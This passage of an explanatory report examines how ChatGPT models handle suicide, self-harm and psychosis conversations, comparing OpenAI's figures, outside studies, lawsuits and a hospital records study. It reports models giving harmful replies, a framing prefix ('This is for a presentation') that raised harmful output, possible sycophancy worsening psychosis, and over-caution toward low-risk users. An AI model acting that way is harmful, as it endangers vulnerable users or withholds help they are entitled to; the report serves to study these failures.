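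Early measurements from real use, however, suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly better than the October model on mental health. They also suggested that it was worse on emotional reliance and about the same on self-harm. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in any of these results because the replies it was looking for were very rare and the trial was fairly small.

Suppose each version of a model answers 10 million messages, and 0.01% of those messages show signs of psychosis or mania. That leaves 1,000 relevant messages per version. If the old model handles 2% of them badly and the new one 1%, the company would expect 20 bad replies from the old model and 10 from the new one. Even though the rate halved, the difference would usually not be statistically significant.

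In the same addendum, compliance on the mental health test varied widely by model. The updated default model complied in 94.4% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in only 46.6%, and its successor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, in 68.4%. Moving a distressed user to another model therefore helps only if that model handles the user's particular problem better.

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed warning signs that are spread over several conversations. For example, someone might write one evening that they can't go on, then ask in a new conversation the next day about doses of a medicine. The second question could look routine by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time.

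OpenAI reports that in cases that ran across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but a rate that rose by half without exceeding 100% must have started at no more than 67%. Before the change, the model therefore gave an unsafe or unintended response in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

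A 50% improvement in the rate of safe responses could also reduce failures by very different amounts, depending on the starting rate. A rise from 40% to 60% cuts failures by a third, while a rise from 60% to 90% cuts them by three quarters.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An incorrect summary could make ChatGPT overly cautious with someone who is not at risk, and even a correct one is sensitive personal data. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary conversations with and without the summaries, but this doesn't show how ChatGPT would treat people wrongly marked as suicidal.

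In its tests with simulated users, OpenAI found large changes from one version to the next:

| Version | Replies about self-harm that complied with policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 90.1% |

Bad replies fell to 3.3% in June and then tripled to 9.9% in August, although OpenAI's online trial showed no matching increase.

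OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in these simulations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also improved in conversations where no single message reveals the danger. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from their predecessors. If OpenAI compared Astra with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, part of Astra's improvement on self-harm may reverse a decline since June, and GPT-6 Sol may not have reversed that decline.

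### Why outside tests found more harm

On 14 October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that GPT-5 gave more harmful responses than GPT-4o. Its researchers had sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported that clinicians had found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

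Timing may explain part of the conflict. The clinicians reviewed the updated GPT-5, but the Center may have tested the earlier version, since it published its report only 11 days after the update.

OpenAI and the Center also had different ideas of a good reply. Earlier models usually either answered a request or refused it. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe completions", in which the model declines the dangerous parts of a request and carefully answers the rest. OpenAI argues that training focused on refusals works poorly when a user's intentions are unclear. The Center argues that the new approach is worse than refusals at preventing unsafe output, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The Center could judge a partial answer about extreme dieting harmful even if it complied with OpenAI's policy.

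In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the Center's test on later models. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, so they had a commercial interest in the comparison.

| Harmful responses | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% | 8.4% |
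| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% | 9.9% |

Adding "This is for a presentation" to the prompts raised GPT-5.1's rate on eating disorders to 83%. It also raised the rate at which GPT-5 offered to continue a conversation about suicide or self-harm from 20% to 88%. The Center's figure of 99% for encouraging harmful chats may therefore depend heavily on how its researchers phrased their requests. An offer to continue is also not always harmful, since a person in crisis may need someone to keep talking to them.

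The same GPT-5 models scored close to 100% on two other tests in the study. One used plainly unsafe requests, and the other used a series of messages to try to extract methods of suicide or self-harm. The models therefore seem to have refused the most obviously unsafe requests but given information in less clear-cut cases, where the Center and OpenAI are most likely to disagree.

In another test, the researchers asked questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. The three GPT-5 models answered every very-low-risk question directly, while Ash did so only about 5% of the time, a drawback to set against its low rates. At the highest risk level, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly. GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, mainly because of one question that it usually answered.

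Stamatis and colleagues tested the models through a developer connection, without ChatGPT's routing and other safeguards, so their results apply to the models themselves and can't be used to determine how often ChatGPT users received harmful responses.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests how OpenAI and its critics could both be partly right. It scored models from 0 to 10 on mental health conversations. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis (8.95 against 8.03), but its advice was less safe (9.28 against 9.79). The largest drop the paper highlights was in a conversation about panic attacks, where the score for advice fell from 9.68 to 7.64.

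*Between Help and Harm* compared even smaller models. It found that GPT-5-nano handled crises significantly more safely than GPT-4o-mini, though risks remained. Neither study tested the default version of ChatGPT that OpenAI updated in October 2025.

Outside testers are also trying to make simulated users more realistic. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians designed simulated users at four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate. Some of these users state their feelings openly and others hide them. Six clinicians and a grader model assessed the conversations using the same form, so a developer can see which part of a reply led to a bad rating.

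Real conversations can still contain things that testers would not think to simulate. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety detector did not trigger.

That case came from an audit by Stamatis and colleagues of 20,000 real Ash conversations. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the detector had missed, and Ash itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. In a separate random sample of 600 conversations, they found six about suicide or self-harm, and Ash had provided resources in all six. This is encouraging, but six cases is a small sample. Even if Ash failed to provide resources in 39% of such conversations, it would still have a 5% chance of providing them in all six.

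### Whether harm to people fell

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main allegation is that the company told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also allege that OpenAI released one model after another without enough testing, and that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

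Private individuals have brought similar claims. Four more sued on the same day with help from the organisation Tech Justice Law, which had already filed a dozen complaints with other lawyers. A California court is handling many of these cases together. In a separate proposed class action, a mother and her two children are suing over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data.

OpenAI told the states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, conceded that no system can be perfect, and said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

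The measured improvements don't resolve these lawsuits. A product can become much safer and still be less safe than its maker claimed, and an update in October 2025 can't undo harm from early that year. The courts have not yet tested the allegations in the complaints, which also can't establish whether harm became more or less common.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that had worsened their psychosis. The notes named ChatGPT in 15 cases. Seventeen of the patients were having their first psychotic episode.

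In 18 cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms that were already present or emerging. The researchers judged that it had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. They based these judgements on clinicians' notes because they did not have the conversations.

Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period made up about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put 16 cases in it. The increase fits concerns about GPT-4o's sycophancy, but more people were also using chatbots, and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues say that their study can't establish what caused the cases.

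They also write that their rate of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, but these numbers measure different things. The hospital rate is the share of mental health patients with a documented case over more than three years, while OpenAI counts possible signs of illness in a single week, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse.

The hospital study covers six months after the October 2025 update but doesn't compare cases before and after it. Such a comparison would have revealed little, because clinicians recorded about one case a month after GPT-4o's release, and a drop from about six cases in six months to three could easily be chance. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs, which could show what the chatbot said before someone's symptoms got worse.
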